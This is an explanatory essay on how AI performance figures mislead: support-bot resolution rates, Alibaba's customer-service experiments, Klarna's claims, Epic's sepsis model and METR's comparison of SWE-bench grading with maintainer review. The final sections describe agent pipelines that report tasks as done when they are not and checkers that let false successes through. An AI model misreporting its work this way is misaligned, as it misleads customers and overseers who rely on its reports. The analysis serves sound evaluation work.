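| Solved | 5,055 |

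Subtracting the 1,175 customers who returned and the 470 who gave up from the 6,700 cases reported resolved leaves 5,055 solved cases, or 50.6 per cent of all conversations. If the company paid $0.99 for each of the 6,700, each solved case cost $1.31, which may still be a bargain. A bot that solves half its conversations is useful, but a manager who plans staffing around 67 per cent will have too few people.

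Until someone investigates the silent customers, the true number of solved problems could be anywhere from 2,000 to 6,700. Even the lower figure assumes that every customer who confirmed a solution was right. Some customers confirm a solution and later find that it doesn't work, as Osmundsen (2026) notes in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, a request to Intercom for a new metric.

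### The recontact audit

A *recontact* is a customer's return with the same issue within a set period. Intercom's correction for returning customers applies only when they reopen the same conversation. Someone who reads Fin's answer, finds it useless and emails the company three days later starts a new record, and nothing links it to the old one. An audit has to make that link. The procedure that a contributor to evidueMaker's thread recommends is roughly this:

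1. Export the conversations that the bot resolved, with the customer's email address or account number and the time of resolution.
2. Export all contacts from the other channels, such as phone, email and any separate chat tool.
3. Put email addresses and phone numbers into one format, so that the same person matches across systems.
4. Flag every customer who made contact again within 72 hours, then repeat with seven days to see how far the number moves.
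5. Read a sample of the flagged cases and mark each as the same issue or a new one.
6. Where the bot promised an action, such as a refund, check the billing system for it.

The reading in step 5 matters because a longer window catches more failures but also more customers with an unrelated question. The recontact rate that Intercom released in June 2026, after Osmundsen's request, omits this step and counts any new conversation by the same customer within 24, 48 or 72 hours. It also divides by all conversations rather than by resolved ones. In the worked example, if all 1,175 customers came back through Intercom within the window, the dashboard would show about 12 per cent. The same customers are 17.5 per cent of the resolved cases and 25 per cent of the silent ones.

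Joining contact records will not find the 470 customers who gave up, because they made no further contact. A company that stopped at step 5 would put the number of solved cases at 5,525. A bot that drives people to give up also improves the recontact rate. Checking the billing system will find some of the 470, but the company has to ask customers to find the rest. If it phoned 300 of the 3,525 silent customers who had not returned, about 40 should report that their problem remained. That sample would give an estimate of about 330 to 610 for the whole group. In practice the estimate would be less certain, since people who have given up on a company may not take its calls.

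evidueMaker asked whether closer to 2 or 20 per cent of customers return on another channel, but nobody who replied had measured it. One user with about 2,000 conversations a month had audited Fin several times and typically found only a handful of false resolutions. This user wrote that in most of them Fin had given a good answer, but the customer had not followed it or had not liked it. Another user, who had worked with Fin at a software company with many support requests, had occasionally seen it "resolve" a case while the customer was still struggling, and blamed a misconfiguration.

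When bosbeest checked four weeks of tickets, 40 in all, nine of the 16 that Intercom had marked as resolved by its support bot, Fin, were not solved. The true rate was therefore 7 out of 40, or 17.5 per cent, instead of 40 per cent. (bosbeest's post gives 12.5 per cent, apparently a slip.) CraftedStays' *When Your AI Support Tool Isn't Actually Supporting Your Customers* contrasts a dashboard rate of 84.5 per cent with the company's own count, in which Fin correctly handled 11.5 per cent of 270 conversations without human help. Most of that gap arises because the dashboard rate is 87 out of only 103 conversations. Out of all 270, those 87 make 32 per cent. Only the drop from 32 to 11.5 per cent reflects disagreement about whether Fin had solved the problem.

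These audits are small, they used different standards, and the people who ran them chose to post about them. The user with 2,000 conversations did not count a case as Fin's failure when the customer ignored a correct answer. That is a fair way to judge Fin, but the customer still had the problem, and an answer that many customers fail to follow may need rewriting. The forum poster evidueMaker was exploring an audit product, and the contributor who proposed the 15-minute check had built a tool to automate it, so both had a commercial interest. On this evidence, false resolutions can be rare at one company and the majority at another, and nobody can tell which is true of a given company without an audit.

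### Two experiments at Alibaba

The best public evidence on whether customers contact support again comes from two randomised experiments on Taobao in 2024. In one, the AI advised human staff, and in the other, it talked to customers itself.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied the assistant for staff. It used Alibaba's Qwen language models to suggest a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which the employee could send, edit or ignore. From 23 January to 19 February 2024, Alibaba gave it to 2,895 randomly chosen employees, while 3,045 others worked without it. All had been in the job for less than a year. The data cover 2.56 million chats, including those from the four weeks before the test.

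Wang and colleagues studied an autonomous agent that Alibaba had developed in May 2024. The agent identified the customer's issue, asked questions and followed standard procedures to reach a solution, while a human worker supervised and could take over. From 15 to 31 August, 302 workers had the agent and 345 did not. It could handle only standardised issues, which made up 5.8 per cent of the study's 680,676 chats. The table compares the effects, and its figures for the agent are based on those eligible chats.

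| Effect of the AI | Assistant for staff | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | 1.1% shorter | About 15% shorter |
| Customer rating, on a scale of 1 to 5 | +0.042 | −0.412 |
| Recontact about the same issue | 0.0 points, within three days | +2.3 points, within seven days |
| 95% range for the recontact effect | −0.4 to +0.4 points | −0.6 to +5.2 points |

The assistant's null result on recontact is strong because its margin of error is narrow. Employees used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, which could have diluted a real effect, so Ni and colleagues also estimated the effect of actual use. Use raised ratings by 0.184 points, but the estimated effect on recontact was again zero, with a margin of about 1.8 points either way. They point out that the assistant did not change what employees had the authority to offer. Employees still had to refuse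 requests outside Alibaba's rules, although they did so more quickly and pleasantly.

The results varied widely between employees. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the fifth of employees who had the lowest ratings beforehand and fell by 0.28 for the fifth with the highest, whose customers also came back slightly more often (0.9 percentage points). Ni and colleagues suggest that the tool disrupted the way the best employees handled several chats at once. Some of the spread may instead be regression to the mean, since employees with low ratings one month tend to do better the next, with or without AI. Comparing them with equally low-rated employees in the control group should remove this rebound. But the estimated gain of 0.81 is about as large as the entire rise in the treated employees' ratings, from 2.18 to 2.98, which leaves almost no room for a rebound. The extra recontacts among the top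 fifth are harder to explain by regression to the mean, because the researchers had not sorted employees by recontact.

The autonomous agent's effect on recontact is less certain. The increase of 2.3 points is not statistically significant, but a rise of 5 points would also fit the data. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, the estimate was 2.5 points and was significant. The agent seems not to have reduced recontact much, and it may have increased it a little.

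The agent finished 35 per cent of its chats without any human takeover. These chats took about half as long as similar ones that humans handled, and customers came back no more often, yet ratings were 0.86 points lower. A manager who looked only at satisfaction would therefore have judged the agent poorly for chats in which it apparently solved as many problems as a person would. Wang and colleagues matched chats on the type of issue, the tone of the first message and the records of customer and worker. But they could not identify which of the human-handled chats would also have run smoothly with the bot, so the comparison somewhat favours the agent. In the 9 per cent of chats that an algorithm escalated because the customer was frustrated or doubtful, the recontact rate was 6 percentage points higher than in comparable human chats, and ratings were 0.93 points lower.

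A bot's recontact rate means little without a human benchmark. In the autonomous-agent study, human workers handled more than 98 per cent of chats with no bot involved, and 43 per cent of all chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. In the assistant study, the figure was 38 per cent within three days. A recontact rate of 40 per cent would therefore be ordinary on Taobao, although most managers would call a bot with that rate a failure. The 17.5 per cent in the worked example could likewise be worse or much better than the rate for the company's own staff. The audit should include human-handled cases of the same type, and ideally the company would choose at random which customers get the bot.

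Current models are far more capable than those available when Alibaba developed the assistant in 2023 and the agent in 2024, so a new agent might well do better on ratings and on difficult requests. But even with a better model, employees would still lack the authority to grant refunds that the rules forbid.

### When faster service is a real gain

Ni and colleagues argue that better interaction has value even when the resolution rate stays the same, and that measures based only on resolution miss that value. This is reasonable, since a customer who waits less and gets a clearer reply is better off. The assistant's average benefit was small, though. Chats lasted 466 seconds on average, so a 1.1 per cent saving is about five seconds. Over the roughly 400,000 after-sales requests that Taobao received each day, that would save about 570 hours of chat time. It would save fewer hours of labour,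 because employees handled between two and three chats at once.

The autonomous agent also had a benefit that its own ratings did not measure. Workers who had it received ratings 0.091 points higher on the chats they still handled entirely themselves, apparently because they switched away from those customers less often. Across all chats, the higher and lower ratings roughly cancelled out, and service was about 3 per cent faster.

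Speed matters more when it lets the same staff help more people. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied an AI assistant for employees who gave technical support to businesses. Ni and colleagues report that the assistant increased the number of issues resolved per hour, most of all for less skilled and less experienced employees, with little average change in the resolution rate or customer satisfaction. An unchanged resolution rate does not suggest that the gain is illusory. An employee who solves 70 per cent of cases and goes from ten cases an hour to eleven solves an average of 7.7 an hour instead of 7. A company with a long queue can therefore solve more customers' problems. If the number of cases is fixed, the gain is freed staff time instead.

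### Klarna's changing account

Klarna made the best-known claims for a support bot in February 2024. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reprints the announcement. Klarna said the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month and did as much work as 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents and finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries fell by 25 per cent.

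The figure of 700 is not obviously inflated. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations take about 420,000 hours, which is the work of some 2,600 full-time employees handling one customer at a time. Klarna's number makes sense if its agents handled nearly four chats at once, or if Klarna discounted the easy conversations. Either way, it measures volume. The drop in repeat inquiries is a much closer measure of whether problems were solved. If it happened because the assistant solved more problems, as Klarna claimed, then the assistant did something that neither of Alibaba's systems did. But repeat inquiries also fall when customers give up or switch to a channel outside the count, and the percentage alone cannot rule that out.

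In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". The quoted sentence does not mention AI, though many people took it as an admission that the AI had failed. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carries the interview, notes that Klarna had also outsourced more of its operations in those years. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that "we're very much still AI-first", although the company was hiring freelance customer service agents. March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski later clarified his remarks. In posts quoted in PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers 'Human Connection' Amid AI Adoption*, he named "everything customer facing" among the areas where Klarna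 was hiring more people because of AI, and wrote that the company had become less dependent on outsourcing.

The same month, Klarna reported that customer service cost $0.19 per transaction, down from $0.32 two years earlier, and that satisfaction had held steady (CX Dive, 2025). The comparison starts in early 2023, about a year before Klarna announced the assistant, so other changes may account for part of the drop in cost. Steady satisfaction is evidence against a decline in quality, unless the decline affected customers with complicated problems, who are too few to move the average, or customers who don't answer surveys.

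By November 2025 Siemiatkowski was crediting the assistant with the work of 853 agents and savings of about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). Klarna had evidently expanded the bot's work while making it easier to reach a person. But these figures measure volume and cost, so they don't show whether the quality Siemiatkowski had complained about six months earlier had recovered.

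## Which failures never reach the dashboard?

The customers who gave up on a support bot left a conversation that somebody could read later, but many failures leave less evidence. An *unmeasured failure* is one that no reported measure shows. This happens when nobody counts the person affected, when nobody learns what the right answer was, when the harm comes after the reporting period, or when an average hides a group for whom the system works badly.

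### People who are never counted

Suppose a company surveys everyone who used its AI tool. Only 20 per cent answer, and 90 per cent of those are satisfied. It is tempting to report 90 per cent satisfaction, but all the company knows is that 18 per cent of its users are satisfied (0.2 × 0.9) and 2 per cent are not. If everyone who ignored the survey is dissatisfied, true satisfaction is 18 per cent. If they are all satisfied, it is 98 per cent. When a share r of users answers and a share s of those is satisfied, the true share S lies in the range

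$$rs \le S \le rs + (1-r)$$

The width of the range equals the share of users who did not answer, so surveying a million users instead of a thousand does not narrow it if the response rate stays at 20 per cent.

Following up a random sample of the silent users narrows the possible range of satisfaction rates. Say the company picks 200 of them, reaches 160 by phone and finds 96 satisfied. Then between 48 and 68 per cent of the 200 are satisfied, depending on how many of the 40 it could not reach are satisfied. Satisfaction among all users is between 56 and 72 per cent, give or take five or six points for sampling error.

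Some people are never on the survey list. If someone opens a benefits agency's AI-assisted form, cannot get past the first screen and closes the page, the agency does not count them as a user. To find such people, the agency has to compare the number who were eligible with the number who applied, and then contact some of those who did not apply.

### Answers that nobody learns

A lender's AI model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 570 of them repay (again with invented numbers). The 95 per cent repayment rate is accurate, but the lender does not know how many of the 400 rejected applicants would also have repaid. The model found every good borrower if none of them would have, but only 59 per cent (570 of 970) if all of them would have. More data on the approved loans will never settle this. The lender could estimate the number by approving 40 of the rejected applicants at random and seeing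 how many repay, but if half of them default, it will have made 20 bad loans.

Hospital dashboards can miss a model's errors on undiagnosed patients. If the model gives a low risk score to a patient with a serious infection and the doctor also misses it, the record contains no diagnosis, so the low score counts as correct and raises the model's measured accuracy.

### Late harm and misleading averages

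Suppose an AI system wrongly approves 3 per cent of insurance claims, and the errors are discovered evenly over the following year. At the end of the first quarter, the claims are six or seven weeks old on average, so about an eighth of the errors have been found and the quarterly report shows an error rate of 0.4 per cent. The insurer can correct for this by comparing claims of the same age, but it has to wait another year for the full figure.

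Few evaluations of AI agents run that long. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers and found that 5 per cent included any measurement over time. Some harms also develop gradually, with no single date. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) gives the example of over-reliance on AI, which builds up over thousands of everyday interactions, none of which would look like a failure in an audit.

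Schwartz and Waters also object to figures such as an "11% hallucination rate", because the people who quote them rarely specify 11% of what, or for whom. If native speakers make up 90% of a tool's users, and it works for 95% of them but only 50% of everyone else, the average success rate is still above 90%.

### How often an alert is right

Suppose 5 per cent of patients have a condition. An alert has 80 per cent *sensitivity*, meaning that it goes off for 80 per cent of the patients who have the condition, and 85 per cent *specificity*, meaning that it stays silent for 85 per cent of those who do not. Both numbers sound good. Among 10,000 patients, though, they produce this:

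| | Have the condition | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 400 | 1,425 | 1,825 |
| No alert | 100 | 8,075 | 8,175 |

Only 400 of the 1,825 alerts are right, or about 22 per cent. This share is the alert's *precision*, or positive predictive value:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\text{prevalence})}$$

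Precision depends heavily on how common the condition is. If 1 per cent of patients have it instead of 5, only 5 per cent of the same alert's warnings are correct. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. When 5 per cent of patients have the condition, the alert classifies about 85 per cent of patients correctly, but a broken alert that never went off would classify 95 per cent correctly.

An alert with a precision of 22 per cent can still be useful. It raises a patient's probability of having the condition from 5 to 22 per cent, which is a good reason for a nurse to spend two minutes checking, but not to start treatment. Problems arise when a hospital has not looked at precision. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Monitoring* describes a model for predicting which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The model passed the usual test of how well it ranked patients by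 risk, but when an oversight committee asked how often its high-risk flags were correct, most turned out to be wrong.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, far simpler than current AI systems. It gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updated the score several times an hour.

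Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations there and got 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the hospitalisations. The model raised alerts in 18 per cent of them but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 12 per cent of its alerts were correct.

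Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. Their results differed because each side counted sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. "However, we know that clinicians miss sepsis," Singh said. A patient nobody diagnosed would have no billing code for sepsis, so Epic's figures could not show whether the model caught the patients who most needed it.

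Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). That is true, but the AUC takes every threshold into account, and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds missed at the low one. It would also have delayed the alerts. TechTarget reports an evaluation of higher thresholds in which clinicians had already acted on a suspicion of infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the threshold.

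Epic also argued, more convincingly, that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time and might otherwise have been missed. They made up 7 per cent of all sepsis cases, or one for every 38 or so alerts. A hospital might reasonably accept 38 quick checks to find one untreated septic patient, provided that its nurses keep reading the alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* records that Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, after nurses reported that there were too many.

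### Did the alerts come before the doctors?

An alert is of little use if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the original model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, 4.9 per cent of which involved sepsis. It calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. It treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

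| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9 per cent of hospitalisations, so an alert that is right 5 per cent of the time is no better than picking patients at random. The model's inputs included clinicians' orders, including those for antibiotics, so much of its apparent performance came from patients whom doctors were already treating. In 85 per cent of sepsis cases, a sign of treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria.

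Part of the drop occurs because prediction is harder early on, when the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders and relied on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Very roughly, 9 of the 15 points that Epic's model lost may reflect the difficulty of early prediction, and the other 6 its dependence on what doctors had done. The strictest test is also a little harsh, because a doctor may order a lactate test without suspecting sepsis.

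This result came from a single hospital, but it fits others. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Texas. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. The sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, below the range that Epic had reported, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic correctly responded that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models.

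### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible method (gradient-boosted trees), and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. In 2025 Danielle Currey and Yasir Tarabichi tested it on 35,076 visits to an emergency department and found an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the original.

Three larger or more detailed evaluations followed. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had tuned the model to their own data and were using its alerts. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a locally trained version on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system, where it ran silently, so that clinicians never saw the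 scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston where the untuned version was running silently.

| | Wong and colleagues | Dutta and colleagues | Tuttle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82–0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 60% (fixed in advance) | 82% | 62% |
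| Alerts that were right | 13–26% | 11% | 14.5% |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria | 1.9–10.3 hours | 3.4 hours | 2 hours |

This is an improvement. On the same patients, Wong and colleagues found that the original model had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and that 7 to 14 per cent of its alerts were right. When they counted only scores from before clinicians showed any suspicion of sepsis, the revised model kept most of its accuracy, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. Where it was right, its median lead over the clinicians was 1.4 to 7.1 hours. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC dropped little or not at all when they discarded scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they discarded those from after the first lactate test.

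Comparing precision between studies at different hospitals can hide the revised model's improvement. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 21 per cent of encounters reached the threshold and 11 per cent of those involved sepsis, close to the original model's 18 and 12 per cent at Michigan. But the revised model caught 82 per cent of sepsis cases, while the original caught a third. Sepsis was also less than half as common in the later study, which lowers the precision of any alert. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently, but the difference in the share of cases caught is too large to dismiss.

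The revised model has no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count comes back, so Wong and colleagues left out of the new figures patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count result. These were 10 to 30 per cent of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system. At Michigan, where the share was 30 per cent, catching 60 per cent of the remaining cases means catching 42 per cent of all cases. The exclusion is a fair way to evaluate the model, since an early warning can do little for someone who arrives already septic, but a hospital that wants to know how much of its sepsis the alert will catch needs the lower figure.

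The evaluations also disagree on who had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same encounters and counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. The model's developers used one of these, Sepsis-3, which requires a culture and antibiotics as evidence of suspected infection. A septic patient whom nobody treated therefore counts as not having sepsis, as under Epic's billing codes. Sepsis-3 also dates the onset late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A warning two hours before onset may therefore come five hours after a doctor would have wanted to act, although doctors may decide faster from a tidy summary than on a busy ward.

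The number of false alarms depends on whether one counts patients or alerts. Each patient counts once in the table, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff have to deal with alerts as they arrive. Tuttle and colleagues repeated their analysis hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. They found 24 false alerts for every true one instead of six, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for alert fatigue, the AUC fell to 0.53, apparently because early false alerts muted later true ones.

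Other hospitals did better on this test. When each score was evaluated separately, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 over an eight-hour horizon, and Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 over twelve hours. Local training probably explains part of the difference, and the method may explain some too. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay and then averaged the results, so their figure was not raised by high scores and sepsis both being concentrated in the first hours.

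### Groups inside the average

Tuttle and colleagues' alert caught 62 per cent of sepsis cases overall but only 35 per cent (19 of 54) among patients under 34. Young patients made up so few of the cases that missing all of them would have lowered the overall figure only to 60 per cent, too small a drop for anyone watching the total to notice.

Judged by AUC, the model looked better for the youngest patients (0.87) than for those over 69 (0.75). It ranked young patients well, but their scores were so low that a threshold chosen for everyone rarely triggered an alert. Among the oldest, it triggered alerts for about a third of the patients who did not have sepsis. A separate threshold for each age group might help both, but the hospitals could only discover this by splitting the results by age.

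Easy cases can also raise a model's overall score and hide weaker performance on harder ones. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68 per cent of encounters were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. They are easy to rank below the patients with sepsis, which raises the overall AUC to 0.89. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for three-quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUC was 0.75.

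### What audits recover, and what they cost

A random audit can find failures that no user reported. But if a reviewer checks 300 random cases and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent. If the failure rate is p, the chance of drawing 300 good cases in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.99 per cent. That rate is the 95 per cent upper bound, which is approximately 3/n for an audit of n cases with no failures. A system that handles 10,000 cases a month could therefore pass this audit and still fail about 100 times a month.

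Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent requires reviewing 3,000 cases. At 20 minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours instead of 100. The bound holds only if reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they miss half, it doubles.

Small audits can miss many errors. Dutta and colleagues checked their data and sepsis labels against 35 random patient records. Even if they found no errors, up to 8 per cent of the remaining records could be wrong, and a sample of 35 drawn from all encounters would include, on average, one patient with sepsis.

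An audit of alerts measures precision but cannot find missed patients, because they triggered no alert. In the example of 10,000 patients, the 100 missed cases are among the 8,175 without an alert, and a random sample of 300 of those 8,175 would typically contain three or four. Finding four would put the number of missed patients anywhere from about 30 to 280, which is imprecise but enough to rule out zero.

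Splitting results by group takes little work when the records already contain age, ward or language, but collecting enough cases takes time. With 54 young sepsis patients, the true share that the alert caught could be anywhere from 24 to 49 per cent. Estimating it to within five points either way would take about 350 such patients, and the hospitals would need about 16 months to collect them at the rate in Tuttle and colleagues' study. IHI notes that no off-the-shelf software yet tracks results by subgroup continuously, and that most health systems lack the staff to monitor outcomes fully.

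A hospital cannot always tell whether an alert was a false alarm. Suppose an alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics, and the patient never develops organ damage. The patient then does not meet the definition of sepsis, so the alert counts as a false alarm even if it prevented the disease. To learn what would have happened to that patient without antibiotics, the hospital would have had to withhold them. Visible alerts can also make the model look more accurate than it is, because a doctor who responds by ordering a culture and antibiotics supplies half of the evidence that makes the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new model went live, which suggests that neither effect was large, though they could have offset each other.

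None of the three 2026 evaluations measured whether the alerts prevented deaths. The evidence for the original model is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found no improvement in how quickly septic patients got antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44 per cent after the alerts began, but they warn that the alerts may have led doctors to diagnose milder cases. If 20 out of 100 diagnosed patients die, and staff then start diagnosing 60 milder cases who all survive, the death rate falls from 20 to 12.5 per cent even though no lives were saved. A hospital can avoid this error by counting deaths among all the patients it admits, not just those diagnosed with sepsis.

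## Why can an agent pipeline pass its checks without doing the job?

An agent pipeline usually writes most of its own log, so it can record a failed run as a success. *False completion* is an agent's report that a task is done when it is not. Ordinary software faults can cause it even when the model is honest and capable.

### How an error becomes a success message

For example, a refund pipeline reads the customer's request, plans the steps, calls tools (the programs that look up orders and move money), checks the result and reports. A customer has paid $80 twice and wants one payment back.

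The search for the payment might time out. When a program cannot do its work, it normally raises an exception, an error signal that stops the run unless other code handles it. Programmers often add code that catches exceptions so that one bad record does not stop the rest from being processed. If that code carries on without reporting the error, it has *swallowed* the exception. Here it returns an empty list of payments, and the model treats this as evidence that the customer paid only once. The pipeline then declines the refund and closes the case.

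Another common fault is a fallback answer. If the refund rules are unavailable, the pipeline may send a stored reply saying that refunds take five working days. The reply is on topic, so it passes a relevance check, but nobody has started a refund.

A pipeline may tell the payment system to send $80 and get back the message "accepted". In many systems this only means that the instruction is in a queue, and the payment can still fail an hour later because the card has expired. Programmers call this an unverified write because the pipeline changed a record, or tried to, and never read it back.

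Finally, the refund may still need a manager's approval. The pipeline's summary reads "I have submitted your refund", which is true but leaves out the pending approval.

All four runs could pass a check that covers only the pipeline's messages, but they would fail one that tests whether the $80 is in the customer's account a week later.

### Why a worse checker gives a better dashboard

Suppose a pipeline has ten steps, each of which works 95 per cent of the time, and one failed step ruins the run. If the steps fail independently, the whole run succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Now add a checker that never rejects a good run but catches only some of the bad ones. For 100 runs:

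| | Checker catches 80% of failures | Checker catches 30% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeed | 60 | 60 |
| Failed runs that the checker catches | 32 | 12 |
| Failed runs reported as successes | 8 | 28 |
| Reported success rate | 68% | 88% |
| Share of reported successes that are false | 12% | 32% |

If p is the true success rate and c is the share of failures that the checker catches, then

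$$\text{reported rate} = p + (1-p)(1-c), \qquad \text{false share} = \frac{(1-p)(1-c)}{p + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

The reported rate goes up as c goes down. A manager who compares the two pipelines by their dashboards will pick the one with the weaker checker. A team that replaces the weak checker with the strong one will see its reported success rate fall by 20 points, although the pipeline works as well as before.

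Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions, because some requests are harder than others. If steps work 99 per cent of the time on half the requests and 91 per cent on the other half, the average is still 95 per cent, but 65 per cent of runs succeed instead of 60. Most failures occur on the hard requests, where only 39 per cent of runs succeed. Agents can also notice and repair their own mistakes. If an agent repairs half of them, the success rate rises to 97.5 per cent for each step and 78 per cent for the run.

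Retries can hide how much a good checker helps. Many pipelines send a rejected run back for another attempt. If every attempt has a fresh 60 per cent chance of success, and the pipeline keeps trying until the checker approves, both dashboards will show 100 per cent. But the share of approvals that are false stays at 12 per cent with the strong checker and 32 per cent with the other, so the pipelines actually complete 88 and 68 requests in 100.

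But suppose the 40 failures are requests that the pipeline cannot handle at all. Each retry then gives a bad run another chance to get past the checker. With up to five attempts and an 80 per cent chance of being caught each time, 67 per cent of those requests will eventually be approved. That adds 27 false successes to the 60 real ones, so 31 per cent of approvals are false, about as bad as the weak checker without retries. (If the checker always catches the same flaw, fewer get through.) This is why it helps to record the number of attempts before approval, since a run that passed on its fifth attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passed on its first.

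### METR's merge study

The best measurement of what an automated check misses comes from programming. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the grader then runs tests the model has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed, and others check that the rest of the software still works.

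In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared this grader with human judgement. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written code changes as they would in their normal work. The maintainers came from three of the 12 projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest), and the changes covered 95 of the 500 problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote the changes. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change.

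Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own past decisions, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted 68 per cent of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with a raw rate of 34 per cent scores 50 per cent.

On this adjusted scale, the automated grader's scores averaged 24.2 points higher than the maintainers', with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58 per cent of problems, and that maintainers would have merged its changes on about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

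The baseline is uncertain because 47 changes is a small sample. The true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 80 per cent, which would still leave a gap of about 16 to 29 points.

Some of the rejected changes fixed the fault, but maintainers turned them down because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Such flaws make the software harder to maintain, but they are not false completions. Other changes broke unrelated code or failed to fix the fault even though the tests passed. METR also tried a more forgiving standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable. The adjusted scores were still about half the grader's, so fussiness over small details does not explain the result.

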